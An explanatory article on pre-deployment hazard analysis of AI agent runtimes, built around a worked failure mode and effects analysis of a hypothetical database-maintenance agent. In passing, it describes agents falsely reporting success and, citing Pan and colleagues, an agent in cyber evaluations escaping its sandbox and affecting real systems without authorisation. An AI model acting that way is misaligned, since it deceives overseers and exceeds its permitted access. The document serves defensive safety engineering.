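# Hazard analysis of AI agent runtimes before deployment

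## What is an AI agent runtime, and what does it mean to analyse its hazards?

An AI agent runtime is the software that lets a language model act. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. It cannot edit files, run tests, query an issue tracker or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. The runtime supplies these abilities. It runs the model in a loop, executes the actions the model's output calls for, stores passwords and memory, and limits what the actions can reach. Many engineers call it a harness. In the glossary for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

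Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering. Before a system goes into use, a team works out how it could cause harm and changes the design accordingly. For an agent runtime, most of the work is determining what can happen after the model produces a wrong output. Engineers developed the methods decades ago for weapons, aircraft and chemical plants. Their use on agents is recent, and there are few published cases.

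### How a model becomes an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The runtime first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Planning happens in the same loop, through a tool for updating a task plan that the model calls like any other.

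*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. A model M inside a runtime H makes the agent H[M]. At step t, the runtime builds a context c_t, and the model generates a proposal y_t from it. The runtime then turns the proposal into an action a_t on the outside world, several actions, or none. Hazard analysis of a runtime is mostly about this step from y_t to a_t, because a proposal to delete a database has no effect on the database until the runtime acts on it.

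### The parts of the runtime

Researchers divide the runtime in different ways. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues name six interfaces: observation, context, control, action, memory update and governance. *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, also lists six components, including a store for the agent's state and "hooks" where other code can intercept an action. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists eleven aspects. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions: a loop, a tool interface, active management of the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model complying. For hazard analysis, it is more useful to look at the seven places where harm can get through or be stopped.

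The tool interface lists the actions the model can take. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of arguments. For example, the Codex shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. Tools can also come from outside the runtime. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a tool server offer tools, data and prompts to a client, which sends requests on the agent's behalf. Anthropic created MCP and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*.

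A sandbox confines an action, typically to certain folders and network addresses. It may cover less than a buyer would assume. Bolin writes, for example, that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

Credentials are the keys and passwords the runtime uses to access other systems. None of the four lists above includes them as a separate item, which is odd because they set the limit on what a mistake can affect.

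Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code keeps a file of notes that the model has written and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes at the start of every session. A false note can therefore carry over into later sessions. When the context fills up during a long session, the runtime replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions may be lost. A safety rule stated only in the conversation may therefore be missing when the agent needs it.

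The approval step holds an action until a person or a program permits it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits files or runs shell commands. In automatic mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the form of the approval to each application. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes using tool labels to decide when to ask the user: a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only is approved automatically, and one marked destructive triggers a confirmation prompt. A tool server can also ask the user for confirmation during a call. Earlier versions of the protocol needed a constantly open connection for this. Since the July 2026 release, according to the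 Model Context Protocol maintainers, the server replies with a request for input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached.

In the basic loop, the stopping rule is that the run ends when the model emits no more tool calls, so the exit depends on the model. Runtimes can add their own limits on steps, time or tokens. The survey traces runaway execution to loops that lack a proper exit. If a tool returns an error, a bare loop that waits for a final answer is not guaranteed to end.

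The log records what happened; Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a local file. The survey found that a more demanding kind of record, one structured so that outside evaluation software can read it, was partial or absent in 14 of 22 systems.

Some runtimes can also undo actions. Claude Code copies a file before the model edits it, so the edit can be reversed. It has no equivalent for databases, external services or deployments, and Anthropic refers users to the permission settings for those.

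### Why the runtime needs an analysis of its own

The runtime is worth analysing because it determines what a wrong output can do. The same faulty database command can be harmless text in one runtime and cause an outage in another, depending on which credential the tool server holds and whether anything checks the command first. Developers can also test a permission check in ways they cannot test a model's good behaviour. Macedo writes that when agents report successes that never happened, instructing the model to be honest is the weakest control, and code that compares the claim with the real state is a stronger one.

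A second reason is that sound parts can combine to make an unsafe agent. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. A model refuses a dangerous request, but the code that reads its reply strips out the refusal. A harmless add-on runs its setup script before the permission check. A sandbox works as intended, but the code that dispatches tool calls resolves a file path outside it. These are ordinary software faults, but they matter more here because the runtime can use the shell, the files and the stored credentials.

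Zhang, Li and colleagues also provide some of the firmest evidence that such faults are numerous. They collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on users' own machines, and wrote rules for finding similar weaknesses automatically. They then tested two widely used code scanners on 217 advisories they had not used to write the rules. The scanners found 21.7% and 13.8% of the weaknesses with their existing rules, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the new ones. On live code, the new rules raised so many false alarms that people had to sort the results by hand. The study covers security flaws in one product after they were disclosed, so it is related to hazard analysis but does not test it. It does suggest that general-purpose checks miss most of what can go wrong in a runtime.

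A fair objection is that model and runtime may be too entangled to analyse separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran four runtimes with four models, plus two fixed pairings, and gathered 52,168 task runs. The ranking of the runtimes changed with the model and with the benchmark. The survey cites a practitioner's report in which one model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from 6.7% to 68.3% when only the format of the editing tool changed. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* adds that developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, and that investments in a harness lose their value quickly.

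These findings concern task performance and orderly completion. They provide little direct evidence about harm, but they still limit what an analysis can claim. A team can study the runtime separately from the model, but its conclusions hold only for a stated version of the runtime with a stated model, and a change to either is a reason to review them. Controls remain most reliable after a change of model when they do not depend on assumptions about how the model behaves.

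### The maintenance agent

A hypothetical case will make the analysis concrete. A software company wants an agent to handle routine maintenance tickets. The first design gives it these functions and permissions:

| Function | Permission in the first design |
|---|---|
| Read tickets | Reads every ticket in the company's tracker, including text that customers wrote; posts comments |
| Edit the code repository | Reads all code; writes to new branches and proposes changes; cannot merge them |
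| Run commands | Runs any command inside a container, an isolated environment with its own file system; has outbound network access |
| Download packages | Installs any package from a public registry inside the container |
| Change the production database | Reads and writes all tables through an MCP tool server, which holds the database credential |
| Keep notes | Writes to a memory file that the runtime loads at the start of each run |

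The company also states the conditions under which it plans to use the agent. An employee assigns each ticket, and the agent works on one ticket per run. It runs during working hours, while an engineer is on call. That engineer approves every write to the production database. The run ends with the model's final message, after 200 tool calls or after two hours, whichever comes first. The runtime logs every call, and the company backs up the database each night. The agent does not handle tickets about payments, security incidents or changes to the database's structure.

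Such a list matters because an analysis holds only under the conditions it assumes. The list should also cover foreseeable departures from those conditions, such as an engineer who has reviewed many requests that afternoon and approves the next one without reading it.

The container limits the damage from a bad command or package, and the company can discard a bad branch, but neither safeguard protects the database. Its tool server sits outside the container, just as the MCP tools sit outside the Codex sandbox, and the company can only undo a wrong deletion by restoring last night's backup.

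### Loss, hazard, failure mode, cause, effect and control

Suppose the agent receives a ticket to delete expired test accounts. The model writes a deletion command whose condition also matches 4,000 paying customers, and the tool server runs it.

A loss is harm or damage that the people affected find unacceptable. Here, the customers lose their accounts and whatever they stored since the last backup.

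A hazard is a state of the system that, under unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss. In this case the hazard is that a deletion command can reach the production database without anyone checking it, and the unfavourable condition was the faulty command. The hazard existed before the ticket arrived, and it would exist even in a month when every command was correct.

A failure mode is a particular way a component or function can fail to do what it should. Here, the approval step should hold every write to the database, but it let this one pass. The cause is that the developers wrote an approval rule that looks for tools with "write" or "delete" in their names, while the server offers a general tool named "run query". Analysts trace the effects of the failure from the component to the whole system. In this case, the server executes the command, which deletes the accounts, and customers cannot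 log in.

A control is a measure that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its effects. For example, the tool server could refuse any command that changes more than ten rows unless it finds a recorded approval.

The model's faulty command is also a failure mode, but of the model rather than the runtime. An analyst of the runtime assumes that the model will eventually issue such a command and asks what safeguards the runtime has against it. Whether something counts as a cause or a failure mode also depends on the level of analysis. The badly written rule is a cause when the analyst is examining the approval step, but the failure mode when the analyst is examining the rule itself.

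A hazard can lead to a loss without any failure mode. Suppose the approval step works, and the engineer reads the command and the ticket, but neither shows how many rows the command will change. She approves it, and the accounts are lost even though every part worked as designed.

### Where the methods come from

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the oldest of these methods. It grew out of reliability work for the US military, which wanted to know how a part's malfunction would affect a weapon or a mission. The armed forces issued a written procedure in 1949, reliability engineers developed the method further in the 1950s, and NASA later adopted a version that also ranks failures by how critical they are. The analyst starts with the parts and works up to the whole system, recording in a table what each function should do, how it can fail, why, and with what effect. Many versions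 add numerical scores for setting priorities.

Three other methods look for hazards in different ways. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Labs developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, starts from one unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each step of a process to find dangerous deviations. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe commands and feedback in a system, whether or not any part has failed.

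None of these methods was designed with language models in mind. An FMEA requires someone to specify what each part should do, which is easier for an approval step or a time limit than for the model. STPA is the right method for the case of the engineer who approves a command she cannot judge.

The work on the maintenance agent has five steps. First, the team describes the system, including its permissions and conditions of use. It then identifies how the system could fail or become hazardous. It turns these findings into binding requirements, which are testable conditions that the runtime must meet before release and that the model cannot waive. It verifies that the runtime meets them. Finally, someone with the authority to refuse decides whether the agent may go into use. If a test fails, or the agent gets a new tool or a different model, the team returns to the first step.

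## How is failure mode and effects analysis carried out on a runtime?

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team fills in a table one function at a time. Each row lists a failure, its cause, its effects and the existing safeguards. The team scores the row, decides whether to change the design, and scores the row again after any change. The method is still in official use. NASA (2024) published a handbook on applying one version of it to Goddard Space Flight Center missions.

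The maintenance agent can serve as a worked example. Its scores are illustrative, not measured, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

### The boundary and the functions

The team first decides what to analyse. Car engineers do this with a boundary diagram, as Barsalou explains in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022). The diagram shows the parts as blocks, what passes between them as arrows, and where the system ends. For the maintenance agent, the boundary encloses the loop, the code that dispatches tool calls, the approval step, the container, the database tool server, the memory file and the log. The model, the ticket tracker, the package registry, the database and the on-call engineer are outside it.

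Before they start, engineers list the things outside the boundary that can disturb what is inside it. Barsalou's examples include variation between parts, changes over time, the operating environment and the way customers use the product. For a runtime, the list would include a new model version, a slow network and tickets that contain hostile instructions.

The team chooses to treat the model as outside the system being analysed, so a wrong proposal appears in the table only as a possible cause of a runtime failure. The team could instead give the model its own row, with the function "propose the right command", but they could not list every cause of failure, and most would be unknowable.

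Choosing the team matters as much as choosing the boundary. Barsalou recommends a team from several departments, with specialists added where it lacks knowledge. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guidance page on AI from Australia's national science agency, warns that the team's expertise limits the quality of the analysis. In the example below, only the database administrator knows about a nightly clean-up job, and without her the team would score the failure as nearly harmless.

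The team then lists the functions, wording each one as a requirement, because a failure mode is a failure to meet a requirement. For example, "Run each approved change to the database exactly once" is better than "Write to the database", which contains no requirement. A team that leaves out "exactly once" could easily miss the most serious failure in the first row of the table.

### From a failure mode to its effects and causes

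For each function, the team asks how it can fail. Quality Digest's explanation of the joint 2019 handbook from the American and German car industry associations lists several types of failure: loss of function, degradation, intermittent or partial function, and unintended function. For example, a change to the database may not run at all, or it may run slowly, only on some days, or on only half the rows. It may also run twice or without approval. AWS's *Applying the framework* suggests asking a standard set of questions about each component's own work and its interactions with other components. The team can also add failure modes from existing catalogues.

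Suppose a ticket asks the agent to shorten the retention period for archived files by 30 days on 900 accounts. The model writes a command that subtracts 30 days from each account's retention period. The engineer approves it, the tool server runs it, and the database saves the change. But the network is slow, so the runtime stops waiting for the reply and reports a timeout to the model. The report doesn't show whether the change was saved, and the model issues the command again. The engineer sees the same request she already judged correct, with a note that the first attempt timed out, and approves it again. The tool server runs the command a second time, which leaves each retention period 60 days shorter instead of 30.

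The analyst next identifies the effects. PTC's *The FMEA Process*, a software vendor's manual, calls for the worst effect on the item itself, on the system and on the mission. The effect on the item is a wrong number in 900 rows, which looks minor. But that night the clean-up job deletes every archived file older than its retention period, including a month of files that customers were still entitled to. The company's nightly backup covers the database but not the archive, so the files can't be recovered.

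The team looks for the cause one level below the failure mode, while the effect is one level above it. The 2019 handbook calls this sequence a failure chain. Here the cause is that the second command carries no mark that would let the tool server recognise it as a repeat. The slow network only triggers the failure. If the team enters "slow network" as the cause, it will probably buy a faster network, and the failure will recur the next time a reply is lost.

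### Existing controls and scores

The team records the existing controls and separates those that prevent a failure from those that detect it. The approval step should prevent bad writes, but the engineer cannot see whether the first write succeeded. The log contains both calls, so anyone who read it would find the duplicate, but in practice nobody reads it until a customer complains.

The team then gives the row three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detection is how hard the failure is to notice, so a high score is always bad. The table below uses the scales from *Implementation guidelines for FMEA*, which AWS wrote for software teams. A severity of 7 or 8 means a significant effect on customers, and 9 or 10 means a severe one. An occurrence of 1 or 2 means less than once a year, and 5 or 6 means monthly. A detection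 score of 1 or 2 means an automatic alert reveals the failure, and 7 or 8 means somebody has to investigate by hand. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effects | Existing control | Illustrative scores (S × O × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one approved change twice | The reply times out, and nothing marks the second command as a repeat | Retention periods are 30 days too short; customers lose files | Engineer approves every write | 8 × 6 × 7 = 336 |
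| Runs a change that nobody approved | An update renames the write tool, and the approval rule no longer recognises it | The tool server runs a faulty deletion; all customer records disappear | Nightly backup | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |
| Saves a false note to memory | The model records a customer's guess as fact, and nothing checks new notes | Later runs load the note; the agent changes the wrong customers' settings | None | 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 |
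| Installs a malicious package | The model misspells a package name, and the container accepts any public package | The package runs in the container; it sends source code to an outsider | Container has its own file system | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |
| Stops before the work is finished | Tests fail at random, and the agent repeats them until it reaches the limit | The branch is half finished; an engineer completes the ticket late | Limit of 200 tool calls | 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 |

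In each row, the analyst assumes that the rest of the runtime works. In the first row, for example, the analyst assumes that the approval step has recognised the write. Barsalou considers this a weakness of FMEA because the method does not cover failures that arise from several events together.

### The action and the second score

For the duplicate write, the team decides that the tool server must reject repeats. The runtime computes an identifier from the ticket number and the exact text of the command, and sends it with every write. The runtime has to do this because a model could generate a new identifier for the repeat. The server saves the identifier in the same transaction as the change. If a command arrives with an identifier already saved, the server returns the result of the first attempt instead of running the command again. The runtime also marks a timed-out write as "outcome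 unknown" and shows this to the engineer next to any later write on the same ticket.

After these changes, the team rescores the row as 8 × 2 × 3 = 48. Timeouts still happen every month, but occurrence falls to 2 because the score counts duplicate writes, and most timeouts no longer cause one. It does not fall to 1 because the model might reword the command when it retries, which would produce a different identifier. Detection improves from 7 to 3 because the engineer now gets a warning.

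Severity stays at 8, because if a duplicate does get through, the clean-up job still deletes the same files. Barsalou points out that better prevention and detection do not change how bad an effect is, and that lowering severity takes a different design concept. In his example, a university planning new housing scored the severity of high renovation costs at 7, then lowered the score to 3 after switching to interior rooms with layouts that it could easily change. The software company could similarly have the clean-up job move files to a holding area for 60 days before deleting them. A duplicate write would then be a nuisance, and the team could justify a lower severity.

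AWS groups such options into preventing the failure, detecting it, limiting its scope and recovering from it, and advises teams to pick whatever lowers the risk priority number most for the time and money spent. Moore, Weber and colleagues (1997), in *FMEA*, a quick reference guide for industry, treat better detection as the last option. The two pieces of advice can conflict. An alert alone, with no protection against repeats, would lower the first row's number to 8 × 6 × 3 = 144, which looks like a large gain for a morning's work. But if the alert reaches the engineer after the clean-up job has run, the customers have lost their files anyway. An agent can act faster than a person can respond to an alert, so the 1997 advice suits runtimes better.

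The action needs an owner and a completion date, and the new scores count only once the work is done. AIAG (2020), the American car industry group that co-publishes the handbook, clarified in a correction that neither the risk nor the priority changes if the team takes no action. A new control also needs its own row because it can introduce new failures. The identifier could cause the server to reject a legitimate change, for instance if a ticket calls for the same reduction twice.

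### The trouble with the risk priority number

The three scores are ordinal, meaning they give a ranking but not the distance between ranks, so the drop from 336 to 48 is not a sevenfold reduction in risk. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains why multiplying such scores makes no sense. Addition requires equal steps between values, and multiplication also requires a true zero. FMEA scores have neither. Celsius temperatures have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 60 degrees is not three quarters as hot as 80.

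On AWS's occurrence scale, a score of 4 means a failure happens once a year, and a score of 8 means it happens weekly. The score doubles while the frequency increases about fifty-fold.

Wheeler also shows that the products are unevenly distributed. The three scores can combine in 1,000 ways but yield only 120 different risk priority numbers, and up to 24 combinations share the same one. For instance, 15 combinations give 360, including one for a fault that makes a car dangerous without warning, affects about one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of discovery during design, and one for a cosmetic fault that affects as many cars and that nobody can discover during design. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) had already examined the car industry's version of the method. It grants that the method is easy to apply but calls it seriously flawed, pointing to gaps in the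 scale and identical numbers for very different failures.

The ranking for the maintenance agent wrongly places a minor failure above a catastrophic one. The unapproved deletion of all customer records scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while the unfinished ticket scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. A team that works down the list would fix the unfinished ticket first and, if time ran out, would not address the deletion.

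AWS's thresholds make this worse. It tells teams to begin with failures that score above 200 and labels those above 400 as high-risk. A failure with a severity of 10 that happens less than once a year can score at most 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, so it is never in the first group, even if it is impossible to detect. A failure of the same severity that happens once a year can score at most 400, so it is never "high-risk". AWS presents its scales as a starting point and asks teams to adapt them. The scales may work tolerably for web services, where many failures are frequent and a team can repair them, but they are a poor fit for an agent that holds a credential to the production database.

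Part of the trouble is that "detection" has more than one meaning. In a factory, it means catching a fault before the product leaves, and Wheeler defines it as detection in advance. On AWS's scale, it means noticing a failure in operation. The lost customer records score 2 on that scale because every alarm goes off as soon as they are gone, though that is too late to help the customers. For a runtime, the team should instead ask whether anyone would notice before the action becomes irreversible. The deletion might then score 9 for detection, which would raise its risk priority number from 40 to 180, above the unfinished ticket but still below AWS's threshold of 200.

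Scores also vary with the people who give them. AWS's *Risk management and mitigation for FMEA* warns that scoring drifts unless teams calibrate it. AWS's *Phase 1* has teams practise on one or two applications and compile the last six months of incidents as a baseline. A company about to deploy its first agent has no such record. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* suggests that a team average scores that differ by one category and discuss larger differences until everyone agrees. Averaging, like multiplying, wrongly treats ranks as quantities. Discussion is better because people who disagree often have different failures in mind.

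### Severity-first rules and Action Priority

Wheeler proposes keeping the three scores separate instead of multiplying them. The team writes them as a code, in the order severity, occurrence, detection, and sorts the codes from high to low. The deletion, at 10-2-2, goes to the top of the list, and the unfinished ticket, at 4-5-5, goes to the bottom. Moore and colleagues propose a simpler rule with a similar effect, under which the team acts first on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10.

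A reader of Wheeler's column raised a good objection to his system, which ranks failures by severity and considers frequency and detectability only to break ties. A failure coded 8-1-1 therefore always outranks one coded 7-9-9, even though the first is very rare and easy to catch and the second is frequent and almost undetectable.

The car industry took a middle course. AIAG's machinery manual (2012) had already advised against using the risk priority number as the main measure of risk and against setting thresholds on it, both of which Amazon's 2026 guide does. The joint handbook of 2019 then introduced Action Priority, a set of tables in which the team looks up a combination of scores to get a rating of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. A high rating requires an improvement or a written justification for not making one. A medium rating should lead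 to one or the other, and a low rating requires neither. Barsalou gives two failures that both have a risk priority number of 120. The one scored 10-6-2 threatens lives and is rated high, while the one scored 2-6-10 is barely noticeable and is rated low.

The three methods give quite different orders for the maintenance agent:

| Failure mode | Scores (S-O-D) | Risk priority number | Action Priority | Place in severity order |
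|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate write | 8-6-7 | 336 | High | 3 |
| False note | 7-4-8 | 224 | High | 4 |
| Malicious package | 9-3-8 | 216 | High | 2 |
| Unfinished ticket | 4-5-5 | 100 | Low | 5 |
| Unapproved deletion | 10-2-2 | 40 | Low | 1 |

Action Priority corrects many bad rankings, but it still ranks an unapproved deletion no higher than an unfinished ticket, which is the ranking critics would most want corrected. In the table Barsalou prints, both come out low, so neither requires action. The duplicate write moves from high to low after the fix, which seems right. For a runtime, a team could reasonably sort most rows by Action Priority and add a rule that every row with a severity of 9 or 10 needs a control, however rare the failure appears to be. This rule doesn't depend on the occurrence score, which is a guess for a rare failure of a new agent.

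Barsalou compared the workload the two methods create by simulating 10,000 random sets of scores. Acting on every set with a risk priority number of 100 or more meant acting on 5,141 sets, compared with 3,199 when acting only on high Action Priority ratings. Acting on both high and medium ratings meant 5,275, which was not significantly different from the 5,141. The methods also gave conflicting results for some sets. Of those with a low Action Priority, 625 had risk priority numbers of 100 or more, and 249 with a high Action Priority had numbers below 100. Because the scores were invented and spread evenly from 1 to 10, the study does not show which method prevents more failures.

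Teams can worry too much about scoring. Another of Wheeler's readers complained that teams argue about scores when they have not properly described the failure, its cause or the existing controls. Wheeler considers risk priority numbers nonsense, but he accepts that doing an FMEA before production can reveal something everyone had overlooked. In the duplicate write example, the useful discoveries were the clean-up job and the missing identifier, and the team made both before it scored anything.

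### An FMEA for AI systems

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026), a perspective paper, is the most direct attempt to adapt the method to agents. It sorts failures into four levels. At the component level, a model, data source or tool fails in a familiar way, for example by giving a wrong prediction or a slow reply. At the level of the operational loop, individual outputs may look plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, trusts an outdated memory, skips a check or keeps retrying. At the level of conduct, the agent exceeds its authority or violates privacy, honesty or human oversight. At the network and governance level, failures involve groups of agents and the organisation around them, for example when details disappear at each handoff in a chain.

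One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cyber evaluations in which an agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended sandbox and affected real systems without authorisation, while human oversight of the test was weak. Checking each level keeps a team from settling on the first explanation. In the duplicate write, the timeout is a component failure, but the fix belongs in the loop, which failed by repeating the write unsafely.

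Their FMEA table then lists twelve failure modes with causes, warning signals and controls. Five of them apply directly to the maintenance agent or to its testing:

| Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or environment failure | Timeouts, changed interfaces, inconsistent results | Sudden rise in tool errors, longer runs | Health monitoring, circuit breakers, robust adapters |
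| Unsafe actions | Ambiguous instructions, excess permissions, wrong target, no way to undo | Actions outside the task, access to credentials, attempted destructive calls | Minimal permissions, independent check before action, confirmation, rollback |
| Poisoned or "zombie" memory | Store accepts everything, no expiry, no way to settle contradictions | Reuse of outdated notes, unsupported claims that keep returning | Filtering of new entries, expiry, veto on contradictions, traceable deletion |
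| Unsound reasoning | Invented premises, omitted constraints | Mismatch between plan and action, contradictions between repeated runs | Checks before action, abstaining, handing over to a person |
| Escape from an evaluation | Reduced safeguards, unintended network access, test targets that overlap with real ones | Traffic across the boundary, changed privileges, probing of production systems | Verified targets, list of permitted destinations, automatic isolation |

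The row on memory would have helped the software company, whose first design had no control on what the agent saves. The signals are also a useful addition because the team can use them to work out what the log must contain.

But the table is not yet an FMEA of any particular system, because it has no columns for functions or effects and no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. The missing effects matter more than the missing scores. For example, the controls for tool failure include a circuit breaker, which cuts off calls to a service after repeated failures but would not prevent a single repeated write. A team discovers this only when it traces what a timeout does to its own database.

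In place of a risk priority number, Pan and colleagues propose to estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the expected severity if one occurs:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

This looks similar to the risk priority number, but the multiplication is valid if the team has a real probability and measures severity in real units, such as files lost. Before deployment, the team rarely has either. Pan and colleagues also note that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and an average can hide the catastrophic ones. The paper's three worked cases cover road tests of self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier, and a simulation of how perception errors spread. None concerns an agent that uses tools, so the approach remains a proposal for agents.

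### Related versions for training, software and agents

Some other recent adaptations analyse something different from a runtime. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, adapts the kind of FMEA that factories use for production processes. Published in 2025 by the self-driving vehicle company Torc, it divides machine-learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. Its template combines each step with guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". In the data preparation step, for example, "missing" leads to the poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model, and the template lists standard data-cleaning procedures in response.

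Some of its pairings are weak. For example, its remedy for choosing the wrong learning algorithm is to tune the algorithm's settings automatically, which does not correct the choice. Schmitt and colleagues state that a proof of concept is still to come. The idea of analysing a process does carry over to runtimes. The software company also has a process, in which people add tools, edit instructions and switch models. The unapproved deletion in the table above begins in that process, with an update that renamed a tool.

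Amazon's guide comes closer to describing a runtime, because it covers ordinary software that calls other services. Ruiz (2026), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for applications on AWS*, presents the risk priority number as a quantitative risk assessment, which the criticism above rules out. He reports that an analysis of failure modes in common AWS services validated the approach, but this is a vendor's account and does not concern agents. The guide's strength is its advice on organising the work. Product owners provide the business context for severity, developers identify technical risks as they plan each piece of work, and planning meetings should grow by no more than 45 minutes. AWS's *Phase 3* adds risk checks to the automated build and release pipeline, along with quarterly reviews. Runtimes change often, so an FMEA that a team revises during normal planning is more likely to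 stay accurate than one it completes only once.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents directly, but it offers a taxonomy rather than an FMEA. It lists twelve types of failure under safety, alignment, transparency, privacy and governance, each with an example. In one, an agent deletes active files because their names match "old". In another, an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 10,000 unintended calls to a service. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues rate five of the types as critical and seven as high, and state that these ratings are their own illustrative judgements, not validated scores.

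Those ratings would be hard to use in an FMEA even if someone validated them. Only two grades are in use, so they barely help rank the list. They also combine the scope of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the problem in time. FMEA scores severity and detection separately. When the software company adds a warning for the engineer, the detection score should improve but the severity score should not change, so that everyone can still see how much depends on the warning.

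## How are failure modes identified before the system has been used?

The software company has no record of past failures to consult, because the maintenance agent has never handled a ticket. The five rows in its FMEA table came from what the people in the room happened to know. To find more failure modes, the team can consult lists of how other agents failed, inspect the runtime's design and code, ask what an attacker could do, and read studies of several agents working together. Each of these methods misses failure modes that another would find.

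### Catalogues from other agents

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is a catalogue based on observed failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) derived it from execution traces, which are records of what agents wrote and did during a task. They analysed 150 traces with the help of expert annotators and sorted the failures into 14 modes. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Cemri and colleagues then built a pipeline that uses a language model to label more traces. Their full dataset has over 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems, covering tasks that include coding and mathematics.

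The 14 modes fall into three categories. System design issues include repeating a step and losing the conversation history. Misalignment between agents includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. The third category, task verification, includes checking a result incorrectly.

Some of these modes need at least two agents, so the team can leave them out. The team has to restate the others as runtime failures, because most MAST modes describe what a model does and the analysis excludes the model. "Fail to ask for clarification" becomes "can't pause a run while the model waits for an answer". The first design has this problem, so if a ticket reads "remove the old accounts", the model has to guess or end the run. "Incorrect verification" becomes "marks a ticket as finished based only on the model's report". "Loss of conversation history" becomes "drops a restriction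 when it summarises a long session". The restriction might be an instruction at the start of a ticket to leave one customer's data alone. The team adds a new row for each of these three failures.

The entries in a catalogue are more useful than its counts. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of failed traces, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed traces and only 14% of successful ones. Neither figure would make a good occurrence score for the maintenance agent. Repeating a search during an investigation wastes a little time, while repeating a write to the database can make customers lose their files.

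Counts can also depend on who labels the failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that most failed runs finished without an error message but gave a wrong answer. When three more language models judged the same outputs, they disagreed about some of the failures. Cemri and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human ones and found high agreement.

A catalogue of failure modes also reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that each keep a private context. Three MAST modes, including step repetition, have no counterpart among those failures because they presuppose a shared process. MAST also lacks some modes found there, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs. The larger gap for the software company is that MAST's categories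 concern whether agents complete their tasks, not credentials, permissions or damage to other systems.

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, compiled a taxonomy of the ways agents can fail. The team interviewed outside developers of agents and worked with research, security and product groups inside Microsoft. It then tested systems by trying to make them fail, reviewed code and threat models, and read research on future designs. The paper describes this process as a failure mode and effects analysis.

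The taxonomy has 27 failure modes. Ten are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other 17 also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents, such as incorrect permissions and memory poisoning. Each entry describes the failure, its likely effects and where it tends to occur, and gives a sample scenario, so a team can copy much of the entry into an FMEA table and adapt it. The list leaves out failures that come from the model alone, and Bryan and colleagues state that it is not exhaustive.

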